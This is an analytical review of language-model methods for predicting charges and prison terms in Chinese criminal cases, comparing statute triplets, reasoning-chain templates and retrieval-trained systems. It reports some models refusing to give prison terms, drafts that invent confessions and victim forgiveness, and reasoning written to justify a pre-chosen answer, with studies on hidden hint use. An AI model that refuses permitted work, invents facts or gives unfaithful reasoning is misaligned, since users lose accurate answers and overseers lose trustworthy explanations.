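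The triplets gave the lowest error in all ten comparisons, but their advantage over the plain text on LAIC-2021 shrinks as the models get larger. It is 3.47 months for the 3B model, 2.50 and 2.27 for the two 7B models, 1.19 for the 13B model and 0.35 for the 32B model. For the 32B model, the plain text alone accounts for 2.55 months (88%) of the 2.90-month improvement.

Shi and colleagues argue from the 32B result that structured law still adds something to a stronger model. But the gap is only 0.35 months, about ten days, and could easily be chance, because the two error measures they report imply a standard error of just under 0.6 months on each 32B average. Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison somewhat more precise than those standard errors suggest, but the paper doesn't report by how much. On the harder cases, the gap is 0.29 months and each average has a standard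 error of more than three months.

These results give little reason to think that the strongest models of late 2026 would gain much from the triplets, although five models from different families are not a clean test of size, and the harder cases don't show the same steady decline. *Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for traffic accident law. Turning the law into executable rules raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the sentencing range from 81.4% with the law as text to 92.2%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 92.1% to 92.2%.

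### The wording and the encoder

LegalChainReasoner changes two things at once, since it rewrites the statute and also feeds it to the model in a different form. To separate them, Shi and colleagues tested intermediate versions on Llama-3.2-3B:

| Law in the input | Mean absolute error (months) | Root mean square error (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.29 | 28.22 |
| Plain text of the articles | 18.88 | 30.99 |
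| Triplets as plain text | 16.96 | 29.01 |
| Triplets through the encoder, without the charge-specific layer | 15.67 | 26.87 |
| Triplets through the full encoder | 15.41 | 25.33 |

Rewriting the articles as triplets lowered the mean absolute error by 1.92 months compared with the original wording. Compared with providing no law, it lowered that error by only 0.33 months and raised the root mean square error. For this model, most of the improvement over the original wording came from removing error which that wording had added. The encoder lowered the mean absolute error by another 1.55 months, of which the charge-specific layer contributed 0.26.

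The extra 1.55 months may have little to do with conditions and consequences. The encoder's vectors are the same for every case with a given charge, and training adjusts them on hundreds or thousands of such cases. They could therefore come to reflect the usual sentence for a charge such as robbery, whatever the triplets contain. Training the same encoder on scrambled or irrelevant text would show whether the content of the triplets matters, and training it on the original articles would show whether breaking them into triplets helps. The ablation includes neither test.

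The encoder needs access to a model's internal vectors, so someone who uses a commercial model through its normal interface can supply triplets only as text. The evidence for the text version comes from one 3B model, the only one of the five that did worse on LAIC-2021 when given the plain articles. A larger model that already benefits from the original wording might not benefit further from triplets.

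### Whether the sentence fits the draft

Mean absolute error can't show whether a draft is coherent, so Shi and colleagues also checked the drafts by rule. The check compares the defendant's name with the one in the court's opinion. It then uses the triplets to test whether the draft describes the same circumstances as the court did. Finally, it tests whether the proposed term is in the range for the circumstances that the draft itself describes. The combined score is the product of the three accuracies. For Lawyer-Llama, a 13B model built for Chinese law, the results were:

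| Law in the input | Defendant | Circumstances | Range | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 56.82% | 71.30% | 40.12% |
| Plain text | 99.41% | 63.18% | 74.39% | 46.66% |
| Triplets | 99.41% | 67.20% | 78.49% | 52.39% |

Again, the plain text accounts for about half of the total gain. Even with the triplets, more than one draft in five included a term that didn't fit its own account of the crime.

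The range column measures internal consistency, so a draft can pass it while getting the case wrong. AttS2S, the older model that mistook a robbery for fraud, scored 76.15% on range, higher than Lawyer-Llama with the plain statute, even though it named the right defendant only 8.45% of the time. The triplet system's 52.39% comes from multiplying the three accuracies, which assumes that the errors are independent. The actual share of its drafts that are right on all three measures could be anywhere from about 45% to 67%, and is higher if the errors tend to occur in the same drafts. The range check may also favour the triplet system slightly, because it defines the circumstances with the same triplets that the system received.

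#### The robbery of the petrol stations

The paper prints full drafts for three cases, including the petrol station robbery, for which the court gave 42 months. BART proposed 30 months, which is below the three-year minimum in Article 263, and Shi and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow the statute. But BART's draft also says that the defendant was an accomplice who played a minor role, and it cites Article 27. That article of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) requires that an accomplice receive a lighter or mitigated punishment or none at all, so a real accomplice to this robbery could lawfully receive 30 months.

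BART wrongly included the minor role, which neither the facts nor the court's opinion mentions. Checking the term against Article 263 would flag this draft because the term is below the range, not because the role is made up. The same check would also flag a correct draft that gave a real accomplice a term below the range. A reliable check on legality needs both the range and the general rules that allow a court to go below it.

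The plain statute did worse than BART on this case. Lawyer-Llama proposed 60 months without any law and 48 with the triplets. With the text of the article, it proposed 120 months under item 4, which covers robbing several times. The case involved two robberies in one night, which the court evidently didn't count as "several", since it sentenced in the lower range. A faithful triplet would contain the same undefined word, so the better result may come more from training than from splitting the statute. In the other two printed cases, on fraud and misappropriated funds, the triplets and the plain text led to the same terms.

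#### Missing general provisions

LegalChainReasoner usually cites the right article for the charge but often leaves out the general provisions on fines, confiscation, mitigation and recidivism. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the triplets, which mainly cover the articles on specific crimes. Leaving out the article on recidivism can change the prison term, unlike leaving out the one on how to calculate a fine.

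In the printed fraud case, the defendant took RMB 620,000 from three victims by promising jobs and favours. The court imposed 138 months, partly because he had committed the first fraud within five years of leaving prison. Lawyer-Llama's drafts gave 120 months, the bottom of the range, with both the plain text and the triplets. Neither draft mentions recidivism.

Adding the missing provision on recidivists would not have helped here, because the facts given to the models don't mention an earlier prison term. It appears only in the court's opinion. Some of the remaining error in these experiments must come from missing facts like this one, and presenting the statute differently can't remove that error.

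The drafts sometimes fill such gaps with invented facts. In the fraud case, the draft written with the triplets cites a voluntary admission of guilt in court as grounds for leniency, although the defendant had disputed two of the three frauds. The draft written with the plain text states that his family compensated the victims and obtained their forgiveness, neither of which happened. Shi and colleagues attribute the system's remaining errors mainly to the triplets' limited coverage rather than to uncontrolled hallucination. Their own examples suggest that invention is also a problem, and the rule-based check doesn't test for it because it doesn't cover confessions or compensation.

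### Scoring the text

Much of the paper's evidence on reasoning comes from word overlap with the court's opinion, which is a poor guide to sentencing. BART has a higher Rouge-L score than Llama-3.2-3B without any law (46.72 against 40.39), but its mean absolute error is nearly 12 months larger. Adding the plain statute raised Llama's overlap to 45.05 but made its prison terms less accurate. Court opinions use a lot of standard phrasing, so a draft can match most of the text and still get the outcome wrong, as changing "42 months" to "120 months" alters only one number in several hundred characters.

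Shi and colleagues also had language models read the court's opinion alongside several drafts and pick the best. On 50 cases, these graders chose the triplet version of Lawyer-Llama for statutory compliance 58% of the time. They chose the plain-text version, the version with no law and BART 14% of the time each. But the rule-based check found the term in the right range in only 12.22% of BART's drafts, against 74.39% of the plain-text version's. Since the graders chose these two equally often, they may have been favoring a general resemblance to the court's opinion rather than compliance.

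A draft's score from a grader also depends on the drafts it is compared with. The same full system on Llama-3.2-3B won 52.05% of the comparisons in the main experiment, 64.26% in the ablation and 36% in the test of pooling methods, and only the competing drafts had changed. So these percentages can rank the drafts within one comparison but can't measure how good any of them is.

### The given charge

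In the main experiments, the system is given the charge, which determines the set of triplets it receives. Shi and colleagues justify this by citing earlier work that predicted charges with more than 95% accuracy. They also ran a version in which a DeepSeek model predicted the charge before Llama-3.2-3B wrote the opinion. DeepSeek predicted the charge correctly more than 99% of the time, and the errors in sentence length were 14.42 months with no law, 14.52 with the plain text of the law and 13.31 with the triplets.

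This makes the given charge a smaller problem than it first appears, at least for these crimes. But the sample came from both the training and the test cases, so the language model had already been trained on the answers to some of them. That may be why all three errors are lower than in the main experiment. Choosing among 12 common charges is also much easier than choosing among the 202 in CAIL2018. If the predicted charge is wrong, the system receives a complete and carefully checked set of triplets for a crime the defendant didn't commit.

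## How do reasoning-chain prompts work, and when do they help?

Reasoning-chain prompts make the model work out the charge and the sentencing range in writing before it gives a prison term. This is meant to prevent mistakes such as a wrong charge. The best-known general version just tells the model to think step by step. Since 2023, researchers have written legal versions that tell the model to follow the steps a judge would take.

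Reasoning-chain prompts helped the models of 2023 and 2024 choose charges, though often by only a few points. Large gains on prison terms appeared only when the system also looked up the law or used a program to do the calculation. These results are dated, because the models are several generations old and newer tests suggest that a fixed template adds little for a capable model.

### Legal syllogism prompting

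A legal syllogism is an argument with the legal rule as major premise, the facts as minor premise and the legal result as conclusion. Jiang and Yang (2023), in *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, turned this into a very short template. Paraphrased, it reads:

> A legal syllogism has the law as its major premise, the facts as its minor premise and the judgment as its conclusion. Read this case: [facts]. Reason by legal syllogism and give the judgment.

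The prompt contains no statute, so the model has to recall the law from its training. Jiang and Yang tested the prompt with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, on 800 cases from CAIL2018, 100 for each of eight common charges. The model named the right charge in 64.5% of cases when asked directly, 58.75% when told to think step by step and 68.5% with the syllogism prompt. They didn't score predictions of statute articles or prison terms.

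The four-point gain over direct answers amounts to 32 cases, and part of it may come from something other than reasoning. Jiang and Yang chose charges that the model already handled fairly well, because its accuracy on a much larger test set was only about 30%. Most of the errors on that larger set were inexact charge names, such as "drunk driving" for the official charge of dangerous driving. A model that first recalls the article may be more likely to use the official name.

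Thinking step by step did worse because the model tended to treat every fact as a crime. In one case a thief gave himself up and the victim forgave him, and the model gave the charge as "theft and surrender". With the syllogism, the model avoided this error by using only the facts that matched the article on theft. Jiang and Yang count that as an advantage, which it is for choosing charges, but it is a drawback for sentencing because it leaves out the surrender and the forgiveness, which are both sentencing factors.

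### A syllogism in four tasks

Deng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Syllogistic Reasoning for Legal Judgment Analysis*, divided the syllogism into four tasks with separate prompts. In paraphrase:

1. **Article retrieval.** List the articles that bear on these facts. (The system searches a collection of laws with the answer, asks the model whether the results cover the whole case, and searches again if they don't.)
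2. **Criminal elements.** Identify the offender and whether they can bear criminal responsibility, whether they acted intentionally or negligently, what protected interest they harmed, and the time, place, conduct and result.
3. **Interpretation.** Decide which of the retrieved articles fit these elements, and explain why.
4. **Judgment.** Use that analysis to give the charge and the penalty.

They compared this chain with a plain prompt on 23,913 cases covering 80 charges. The table gives the percentage of the courts' answers that matched each model's first answer:

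| Model | Charge: plain | Charge: syllogism | Article: plain | Article: syllogism | Penalty: plain | Penalty: syllogism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 20.78 | 32.96 | 20.72 | 29.74 | 9.29 | 49.00 |
| text-davinci-002 | 11.68 | 23.62 | 18.32 | 15.50 | 5.60 | 35.61 |
| text-davinci-003 | 31.28 | 41.07 | 23.77 | 26.47 | 47.61 | 60.38 |
| ChatGPT | 44.32 | 55.02 | 32.85 | 36.07 | 28.01 | 53.24 |

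The very large penalty gains are in a score based on the type of penalty, not the number of months, with less credit for vague ranges of imprisonment. A correct range *w* months wide scores 1 ÷ log₁₂(*w*) if *w* is more than 12, so "three to ten years" scores 0.56 of a point. With the plain prompt, ChatGLM and text-davinci-002 tended to reply that they had too little information to set a sentence, so much of their improvement came from giving an answer at all.

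The chain also inserts statutes into the prompt, and most of the gain depended on this. When Deng, Pei and colleagues removed the article search and had ChatGPT judge from the criminal elements alone, it scored 39.86 on charges and 25.13 on penalties, below the plain prompt on both. When they kept the search but gave ChatGPT the raw facts instead of the elements, it scored 52.30 and 46.20. So writing out the elements added 2.7 of the 10.7 points gained on charges, and 7.0 of the 25.2 gained on penalties.

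LawBench found that giving models the text of the relevant statute article did not reliably improve their predictions of prison terms. However, its prompts already named the charge, and it scored how far each predicted term was from the court's, not whether it fell within the statutory range.

The project also produced a dataset of written analyses drafted by ChatGPT, and 22 people with legal backgrounds corrected 11,239 of them. Measured against the corrected versions, ChatGPT identified the offender correctly in 99.61% of cases but the protected interest in only 48.26%. These figures probably overstate ChatGPT's accuracy, since the reference answers began as its own drafts.

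### Comparing similar charges

A syllogism goes straight to one rule, which is risky when several charges fit similar conduct. Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction*, found that listing candidate charges in the prompt helps models recall the law. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction*, had the model produce the candidates itself. Their method, ADAPT, is short for Ask-Discriminate-Predict:

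1. **Ask.** Describe the defendant's position, the conduct and its results, who or what it harmed, and the defendant's state of mind.
2. **Discriminate.** List the charges that might apply, compare each with the facts, and explain how they differ.
3. **Predict.** Choose the charge and the articles.

As a prompt, ADAPT made little difference. On 1,120 cases from CAIL2018, Qwen2-72B predicted charges with 58.4% accuracy using ADAPT, against 56.9% with a general step-by-step chain and 57.4% with worked examples alone. For law articles, the general chain was better, at 62.9% against 59.7%. With the smaller Qwen2-7B, ADAPT was ahead on articles and slightly behind on charges. ADAPT had the best macro-F1 on both tasks with both models, so it may help more with uncommon charges. The team dropped prison terms from this test because the models usually refused to give them.

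The gains were larger after fine-tuning. Qwen2-7B, trained on written ADAPT chains, reached 77.9% on charges, 78.3% on articles and 37.9% on prison terms sorted into 11 bands. The same model trained on general reasoning chains reached 74.8%, 75.6% and 31.5%. Compared with training on the answers alone, ADAPT improved the score by 16.7% on the hardest quarter of charges but only 1.4% on the easiest, as expected of a method for telling similar charges apart.

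The training also included a separate exercise on sentencing factors. Without it, accuracy on prison terms fell to 36.0%, while accuracy on charges barely changed. This supports the idea that reasoning chains for choosing charges and for choosing a term need different steps.

Uni-LAP successfully pairs a classifier with a language model that can consider answers outside the classifier's list. But when Deng, Mao and colleagues replaced their model's own candidates with a classifier's, accuracy on charges fell from 77.9% to 70.2%. They found that the classifier often left out the right answer. The list had always contained it during training, so the model had not been trained to reject a bad list.

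### One theft, two templates

The following invented case illustrates what two of the templates make explicit. Li, who repairs printers, takes a laptop worth RMB 6,000 from a customer's empty office and sells it. He later confesses.

With the legal syllogism, a good answer would look roughly like this:

- **Major premise:** Article 264 punishes theft of a "large" amount with up to three years' imprisonment or a lighter measure.
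- **Minor premise:** Li secretly took a laptop worth RMB 6,000.
- **Conclusion:** Li is guilty of theft and receives eight months.

With ADAPT, it would look more like this:

- **Ask:** Li is a repairman with no public office. He took the laptop without the owner's knowledge, harmed the owner's property rights and acted intentionally.
- **Discriminate:** Theft, robbery and embezzlement by an employee are possible. Robbery requires force or threats, and Li used neither. Embezzlement requires taking the employer's property, and the laptop belonged to a customer.
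- **Predict:** Li is guilty of theft under Article 264 and receives eight months.

The syllogism includes the sentencing range, so a reader can see that eight months is lawful. ADAPT includes the reasons the other charges don't apply, but it might omit the range. Neither chain uses Li's confession or gives a reason for choosing eight months over four or twenty. A sentencing template would need further steps, such as choosing a starting point within the range and adjusting it for each factor.

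### Room for an acquittal

All three templates assume that the defendant is guilty, and most of the datasets contain only convictions. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022) added innocent cases to CAIL for this reason. The problem also affects models trained on such data. In *Beyond Guilt* (2024), Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model, got 61.07% of guilty cases right and none of the innocent ones.

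Their remedy follows a three-stage test from criminal law theory in Germany, Japan and China. The conduct must match the elements of an offence, it must be unlawful, and the person must be culpable. The prompts, paraphrased, are:

1. **Elements:** What charge do these facts support?
2. **Unlawfulness:** Did the defendant act in self-defence or out of necessity? Answer yes or no.
3. **Culpability:** Was the defendant under the age of responsibility, deaf, mute or blind, or unable to control their actions because of mental illness? Answer yes or no.

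The charge stands only if the answers to the second and third questions are both no.

Zhang and colleagues created innocent cases by having a language model rewrite half of the convictions in their dataset. For example, it reduced the timber in an illegal logging case to three cubic metres, when the offence requires ten. On 560 cases adapted from CAIL2018, Qwen2-7B's accuracy rose from 29.82% with a direct question to 50.71% with the three stages. With a prompt that only told the model to consider innocence, accuracy was 35.18%.

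A program that acquitted everybody would score 50% on this test, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Macro-F1, on which such a program would score close to zero, rose only from 27.14 to 32.68. After fine-tuning, the three stages raised accuracy from 82.68% to 86.96%, a gain that acquitting everyone can't explain. The study covers charges and acquittals but not prison terms.

The template's culpability question is also too broad, because it leads to the acquittal of offenders who are blind or both deaf and mute. Under Article 19 of the Criminal Law, these offenders are still guilty, though courts may reduce or waive their punishment.

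Rewritten cases may be easier than real ones because the rewriting model tends to state the exonerating fact plainly. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) uses real Korean acquittals instead and sorts them by the same three stages. They include 49 cases of justifiable acts and 20 that were decided on the defendant's capacity to tell right from wrong.

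### Drafting the opinion in parts

A judge's written opinion has to justify the charge, the articles and the term, and each needs different knowledge. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of LLMs in Court View Generation*, therefore drafted each part separately:

- For the charge, the model reads two similar cases and a note on how their charges differ. A language model wrote these notes in advance.
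- For the articles, it reads the same cases and the text of four articles that might apply.
- For the prison term, it answers set questions about the facts, such as the quantity of drugs. A Python program then calculates the term from official penalty rules. A language model wrote the programs and experts checked them.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 2,122 cases from 2022, which postdate its training data. The baseline was the same model given two similar cases but no other legal knowledge. Over this baseline, the F1 score rose from 83.49 to 90.13 on charges and from 57.08 to 74.13 on law articles. The share of predicted prison terms within 25% of the court's rose from 26.07% to 43.74%.

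The program accounts for most of the improvement in prison terms. On another dataset, the method raised the share of drug trafficking sentences within 25% of the actual term from 11.21% to 71.05%. For fraud, the share rose only from 18.30% to 39.01%, because the amount is harder to extract when a case mentions several sums or the defendant has repaid part of the money.

Human raters also found that the reasons fitted the results slightly better, at 4.39 out of 5 against 4.10. But the system inserts the prison term into a stock sentence, so a draft can argue the charge and articles well without explaining the length of the term.

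### Why a chain can help, and how it fails

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A model that answers immediately has to produce "36 months" before it has written anything about the sentencing range. A reasoning chain can make it choose the range first. In Deng's case, a model that has just written "three to ten years" is unlikely to propose one year.

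Because each step builds on earlier ones, an early error can carry through to the conclusion. Jiang and Yang found a chain that began with the false rule that negligently causing serious injury counts as intentional injury, and ended with the wrong charge. Longer chains have more steps where an error can occur. If each of four steps is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, only 66% of chains are right throughout.

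Some chains reach the right answer despite an error. In one robbery case, the model cited Article 266, which covers fraud, in its syllogism but still concluded that the crime was robbery. Its answer evidently didn't come from the cited article, which suggests a different kind of failure, in which the model already favours an answer and writes reasons to fit it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) put hints into questions that were not about sentencing and checked whether a model's reasoning acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so 74.8% of the time. An earlier study with less explicit hints put the figure at 39%.

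The larger model that wrote ADAPT's training chains was given the correct charges and told to conclude that they were the most appropriate, so the chains justify answers chosen in advance. The results show that such chains can still teach a smaller model to choose better. But a persuasive chain from the smaller model is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. A more informative test would be to change one fact, such as the sum stolen, and see whether the reasoning and the prison term both change as the law requires.

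### Models that already reason at length

Reasoning models write a long chain before answering without any special prompt. Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*, compared several with ordinary models, using 300 cases from each of three datasets. CMDL and MultiLJP contain cases with several defendants. These are the accuracies on prison terms for six of the nine models:

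| Model | Reasoning model | CAIL2018 (one defendant) | CMDL | MultiLJP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 52.00% | 33.58% | 34.65% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 50.67% | 31.03% | 28.51% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes | 48.33% | 29.90% | 36.17% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 50.33% | 29.92% | 24.84% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 48.33% | 30.07% | 27.68% |
| GPT-4o | No | 37.33% | 27.50% | 23.10% |

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the most closely matched pair, since DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. In cases with one defendant, R1 leads by four out of 300, which could easily be chance. Its lead is larger on MultiLJP, perhaps because long reasoning helps more when the model has to keep track of who did what.

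Yu and colleagues also examined 30 of R1's wrong sentences from each dataset and found mistakes similar to those made with the older prompts. In one case, R1 chose contract fraud instead of ordinary fraud and based the sentence on the wrong charge. In another, it relied on an outdated article about running a gambling house. Sometimes it referred to "similar precedent cases" from memory and settled on 18 months without showing how it derived the figure.

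These comparisons are between models, so they can't show what a legal template would add. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) tests templates more directly, though on general legal analysis and with small models. A human-designed reasoning chain raised the quality score of Llama3-8B-Chinese from 29.63 to 60.37 and of GLM4-9B from 52.38 to 70.88. Qwen2.5-7B, which started highest, went from 65.73 to 65.44. Prompts that let the models devise their own steps worked better than the human-designed chain.

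A model can also be too weak to benefit. In *LAMUS* (2026), a study that classified sentences of text from US court opinions, only models with at least about 8 billion parameters gained consistently from step-by-step prompts. These results suggest that a template helps most when a model can follow the steps but wouldn't take them unprompted. The tasks differ too much to say exactly which models those are, but the best models of late 2026 probably already take such steps unprompted.

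Longer reasoning isn't always more accurate. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) found that models spent more computation on wrong answers than on right ones when comparing US cases. Hard questions probably take longer and produce more errors, so this doesn't show that the extra thinking did harm. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models grade Chinese legal answers, turning on thinking mode usually improved accuracy.

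No experiment here compares the prison terms that a current reasoning model drafts for the same criminal cases with and without a legal template. A template would most likely make such a model's draft easier to check, with the sentencing range stated before the prison term. Newer systems train the model on the reasoning steps, as *JPO* (2026) does, or let it search for law while it reasons, as Chen and colleagues do. The agent in *LegalEvolver* (2026) has separate search tools for 491 articles of criminal law, past cases, 7,214 clauses of judicial interpretations, and sentencing guidelines.

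## What happens when a model looks up law while it reasons?

Statute injection requires someone to decide in advance what law the model needs, which is hard in sentencing because some legal questions only come up during the reasoning. In Deng's fraud case, the need for the Hunan rules becomes clear only after the model reads Article 266, which doesn't define a "huge" amount. Chen and colleagues therefore built MSR², a system that can pause its reasoning, search for law and continue with the results.

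MSR² predicted the correct range of prison terms for 44% of test cases, compared with 15% for the same base model answering directly. Most of that gain required training, and the experiments don't establish how much of it came from searching.

### One run of the system

MSR² uses Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and gives it four collections to search:

- 51,784 articles of law
- about 1,200 legal books, split into 780,035 passages
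- 10,714,118 criminal judgments
- 200 regional sentencing guidelines

For each search, the model writes a query, names a collection and receives the three best matches. The system uses vector search for statutes, keyword search for judgments and guidelines, and both for books. Keyword search suits judgments because offence names, sums of money and stock phrases recur word for word. The model has up to eight turns to reach an answer.

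The run that Chen and colleagues print for Deng's case goes like this:

1. The model identifies the conduct as fraud.
2. It lists the sentencing factors, including the RMB 50,000, the victim's forgiveness and the admission of guilt.
3. It searches the statutes for fraud and gets Article 266 with its three ranges.
4. It notes that the article doesn't settle whether RMB 50,000 is "large" or "huge", and searches the guidelines. They treat the sum as huge, so the range is three to ten years.
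5. It searches the guidelines again for the effect of forgiveness, and learns that compensation with forgiveness can lower the baseline term by up to 40%.
6. It decides on a lighter sentence and gives three years, the bottom of the range.

The model reached the same sentence as the court, in much the same way. But it never set a baseline in months, so it had no figure to reduce by 40%. It could still reach the court's sentence because the full reduction would bring any baseline of up to five years down to the three-year minimum. A case that belonged in the middle of the range would be a harder test.

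PLJP, Wu and colleagues' 2023 system, also cited Article 266 but put RMB 50,000 in the sentencing range of up to three years and proposed one to two years. PLJP looks up past cases but not guidelines, so it did not have Hunan's threshold between sentencing ranges.

### Rewarding the answer and the factors

Chen and colleagues trained MSR² with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better kinds of attempt more likely. Nobody has to write model searches for it to copy. For each training case, the model wrote eight complete attempts, searches included, and each attempt earned a reward:

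*R* = (1 − 0.2) × outcome + 0.2 × quality of the factors

The outcome part compares the predicted term with the court's. For the quality part, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, scores the list of sentencing factors out of ten, deducting points for factors that the facts contradict or don't support. If both parts run from 0 to 1, a correct term with a list scored 0.5 earns 0.9, and a wrong term with a perfect list earns 0.2.

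The training method then compares each attempt with the others at the same case. The advantage of attempt *i* is (*R*ᵢ − mean) ÷ (σ + ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the eight rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of the words in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. It skips the retrieved text, which the model didn't write, and a penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its starting point.

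The factor score matters more than its weight of 0.2 suggests. If all eight attempts at a hard case get the term wrong and earn the same outcome score, the outcome score alone would give each an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from the case. Adding the factor score makes their total scores differ, and because the formula divides by σ, even small differences produce a full-sized update, which in such cases depends only on the grader.

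The grader's reliability therefore matters, and the evidence for it is only moderate. On 100 cases, Qwen3-32B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with those of Qwen3-235B and 0.44 with those of DeepSeek-V3, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the two larger models' scores wasn't much higher, at 0.55.

### From 15% to 44%

These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the two test sets, with prison terms sorted into ten bands:

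| Version of Qwen3-8B | CJO22: interval accuracy | CJO22: macro-F1 | CAIL2018: interval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15.14% | 11.28 | 11.38% |
| Written reasoning | 22.67% | 18.87 | 20.57% |
| Reasoning with retrieval, untrained | 29.03% | 20.95 | 28.16% |
| Fine-tuning, no retrieval | 37.63% | 19.87 | 41.84% |
| Full MSR² | 44.29% | 28.07 | 46.18% |

Written reasoning added 7.5 points on CJO22, and retrieval added another 6.4. Training the model to reason and search added 15.3, more than the other two steps together.

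Fine-tuning without retrieval also did far better than prompting with retrieval. A model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of criminal sentences has learned what courts usually give for theft or fraud, while the untrained model has to infer this from three search results at a time. But the fine-tuned model has a slightly lower macro-F1 than the untrained model with retrieval, so its accuracy must come largely from the common sentencing bands. MSR² scores higher than both on accuracy and macro-F1.

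Chen and colleagues didn't report a version of MSR² with the same reinforcement learning but no retrieval, so the table doesn't show how much retrieval helps. MSR²'s 6.7-point lead over the fine-tuned model could come from the law it looks up, the different training method, or the factor reward.

#### Larger models

Written reasoning helped much less in a larger model. Qwen3-32B scored 28.45% on CJO22 when it answered directly and 30.09% when it reasoned first, a difference of 28 cases out of 1,698. The table lists identical figures for Qwen3-14B with and without reasoning on all four metrics and both datasets, probably because of a copying error.

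Chen and colleagues point out that their 8B system beats Qwen3-235B, which scored 37.28%. But the larger model was less than a point behind in macro-F1 (27.29 against 28.07), even though it answered without task-specific training, retrieval or written reasoning. The comparison shows that training can make up for size, but it leaves open whether a strong model with the same search tools would still need the training. The best models of late 2026 are also far stronger than Qwen3-235B.

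#### Older classifiers

Text classifiers that can neither reason nor search did better than the prompted Qwen3-8B. On CJO22, RoBERTa scored 35.34% and a simple linear classifier that uses word frequencies scored 33.16%, while Qwen3-8B prompted with reasoning and retrieval scored 29.03%. On CAIL2018, the word-frequency classifier scored 42.05%, slightly above the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and only four points below MSR².

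This result casts doubt on interval accuracy as a measure of legal reasoning. A program that counts words does not apply legal thresholds or assess confessions, so much of its score must come from predicting the usual sentence for cases that use certain words. MSR²'s lead over that classifier grows to 11 points on CJO22, whose cases are later than the training data. This suggests that the language model relies less on patterns specific to one dataset than the classifier does.

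### Statutes alone and several sources

To test the parts of MSR², Chen and colleagues trained one version without the factor reward and another that could search only the statutes. The table shows their interval accuracy on CJO22 at four points in training:

| Training step | Full system | No factor reward | Statutes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.03% | 29.03% | 28.09% |
| 40 | 35.92% | 33.04% | 32.69% |
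| 100 | 37.40% | 33.51% | 35.10% |
| 140 | 38.40% | 36.22% | 35.10% |

Before training, access to guidelines, judgments and books added less than one point, or 16 cases. By step 140, it added 3.3 points, or 56 cases. The model had these sources all along, so it seems to have needed training before it could make use of them.

Two other studies help explain why. A model may not search when it should. *LRAS* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which a model was given a search tool for 705 legal questions it had got wrong. It used the tool on only 202 of them and corrected 58. A model may also search for the wrong thing. *LegalEvolver* gives the example of a defendant who borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A useful query has to include whether the victim meant to hand the phone over, because that separates fraud from theft here. A search for the elements of fraud misses this question.

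The ablation can't show which of the extra sources helped, because the statutes-only version leaves out guidelines, judgments and books all at once. Deng's case suggests that guidelines helped most, but they matter that much only where a regional threshold determines the sentencing range.

The full system also ends this table at 38.40%, almost six points below the headline figure of 44.29%. The discussion of the ablation doesn't explain the difference, but the training settings suggest a reason. The training set had about 65,700 cases and each step used 256, so one pass takes about 257 steps. The table stops at step 140, just past halfway, and the headline score probably comes from a later version of the model. Accuracy would then have had to rise faster after step 140 than it did before, since it gained only 2.5 points between steps 40 and 140 and nothing in the last 20. Either way, the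 3.3-point gain from the extra sources was measured in a half-trained system and could be larger or smaller at the end of training.

### What past cases contribute

PLJP, in which a language model chooses among a classifier's candidate answers, uses past cases in a more controlled way. The language model first summarizes the facts as the defendant's motive, the conduct, and later circumstances such as a surrender. For each of three candidate answers, the system then searches 4,000 stored cases for the most similar one that had that answer, so each retrieved case illustrates one possible answer.

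Wu and colleagues tested what each part adds to accuracy on prison terms in CJO22:

| Version of PLJP | Interval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.52% |
| No condensed facts when searching for cases | 36.27% |
| No past cases | 35.81% |
| With a written explanation of the answer | 35.35% |
| No candidate answers | 32.55% |

Including the past cases raised the score by almost eight points. Asking the model to explain its answer lowered it by about as much, contrary to the usual finding that written reasoning helps. The model was text-davinci-003, however, and a modern reasoning model might show no drop.

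The full PLJP system originally scored 43.52%, 13 cases behind MSR²'s 44.29% on the same test set. Chen and colleagues' table lists PLJP at only 27.92% because they reran it with GPT-4o-mini. It isn't clear whether the new language model or another change caused the drop of more than 15 points. On CAIL2018, PLJP's original score of 48.72% is higher than MSR²'s 46.18%, although each team drew its own random sample.

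Other baselines don't resolve this discrepancy. BERT, a standard text classifier, scored 36.80% on CJO22 in the PLJP paper and 33.57% in the MSR² paper. Three older models have identical scores in both papers on all four metrics, so Chen and colleagues probably copied those figures. The claim that looking up law while reasoning beats reading three well-chosen precedents depends on which PLJP result is right.

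#### GLARE

Past cases also helped most in *GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025), a system that searches the web as it reasons. *GLARE* gives a model a list of similar charges, to stop it from settling on one too early, and a set of past cases with written explanations of why the court's charge fits and similar ones don't. The model can also run searches when it lacks a definition or threshold.

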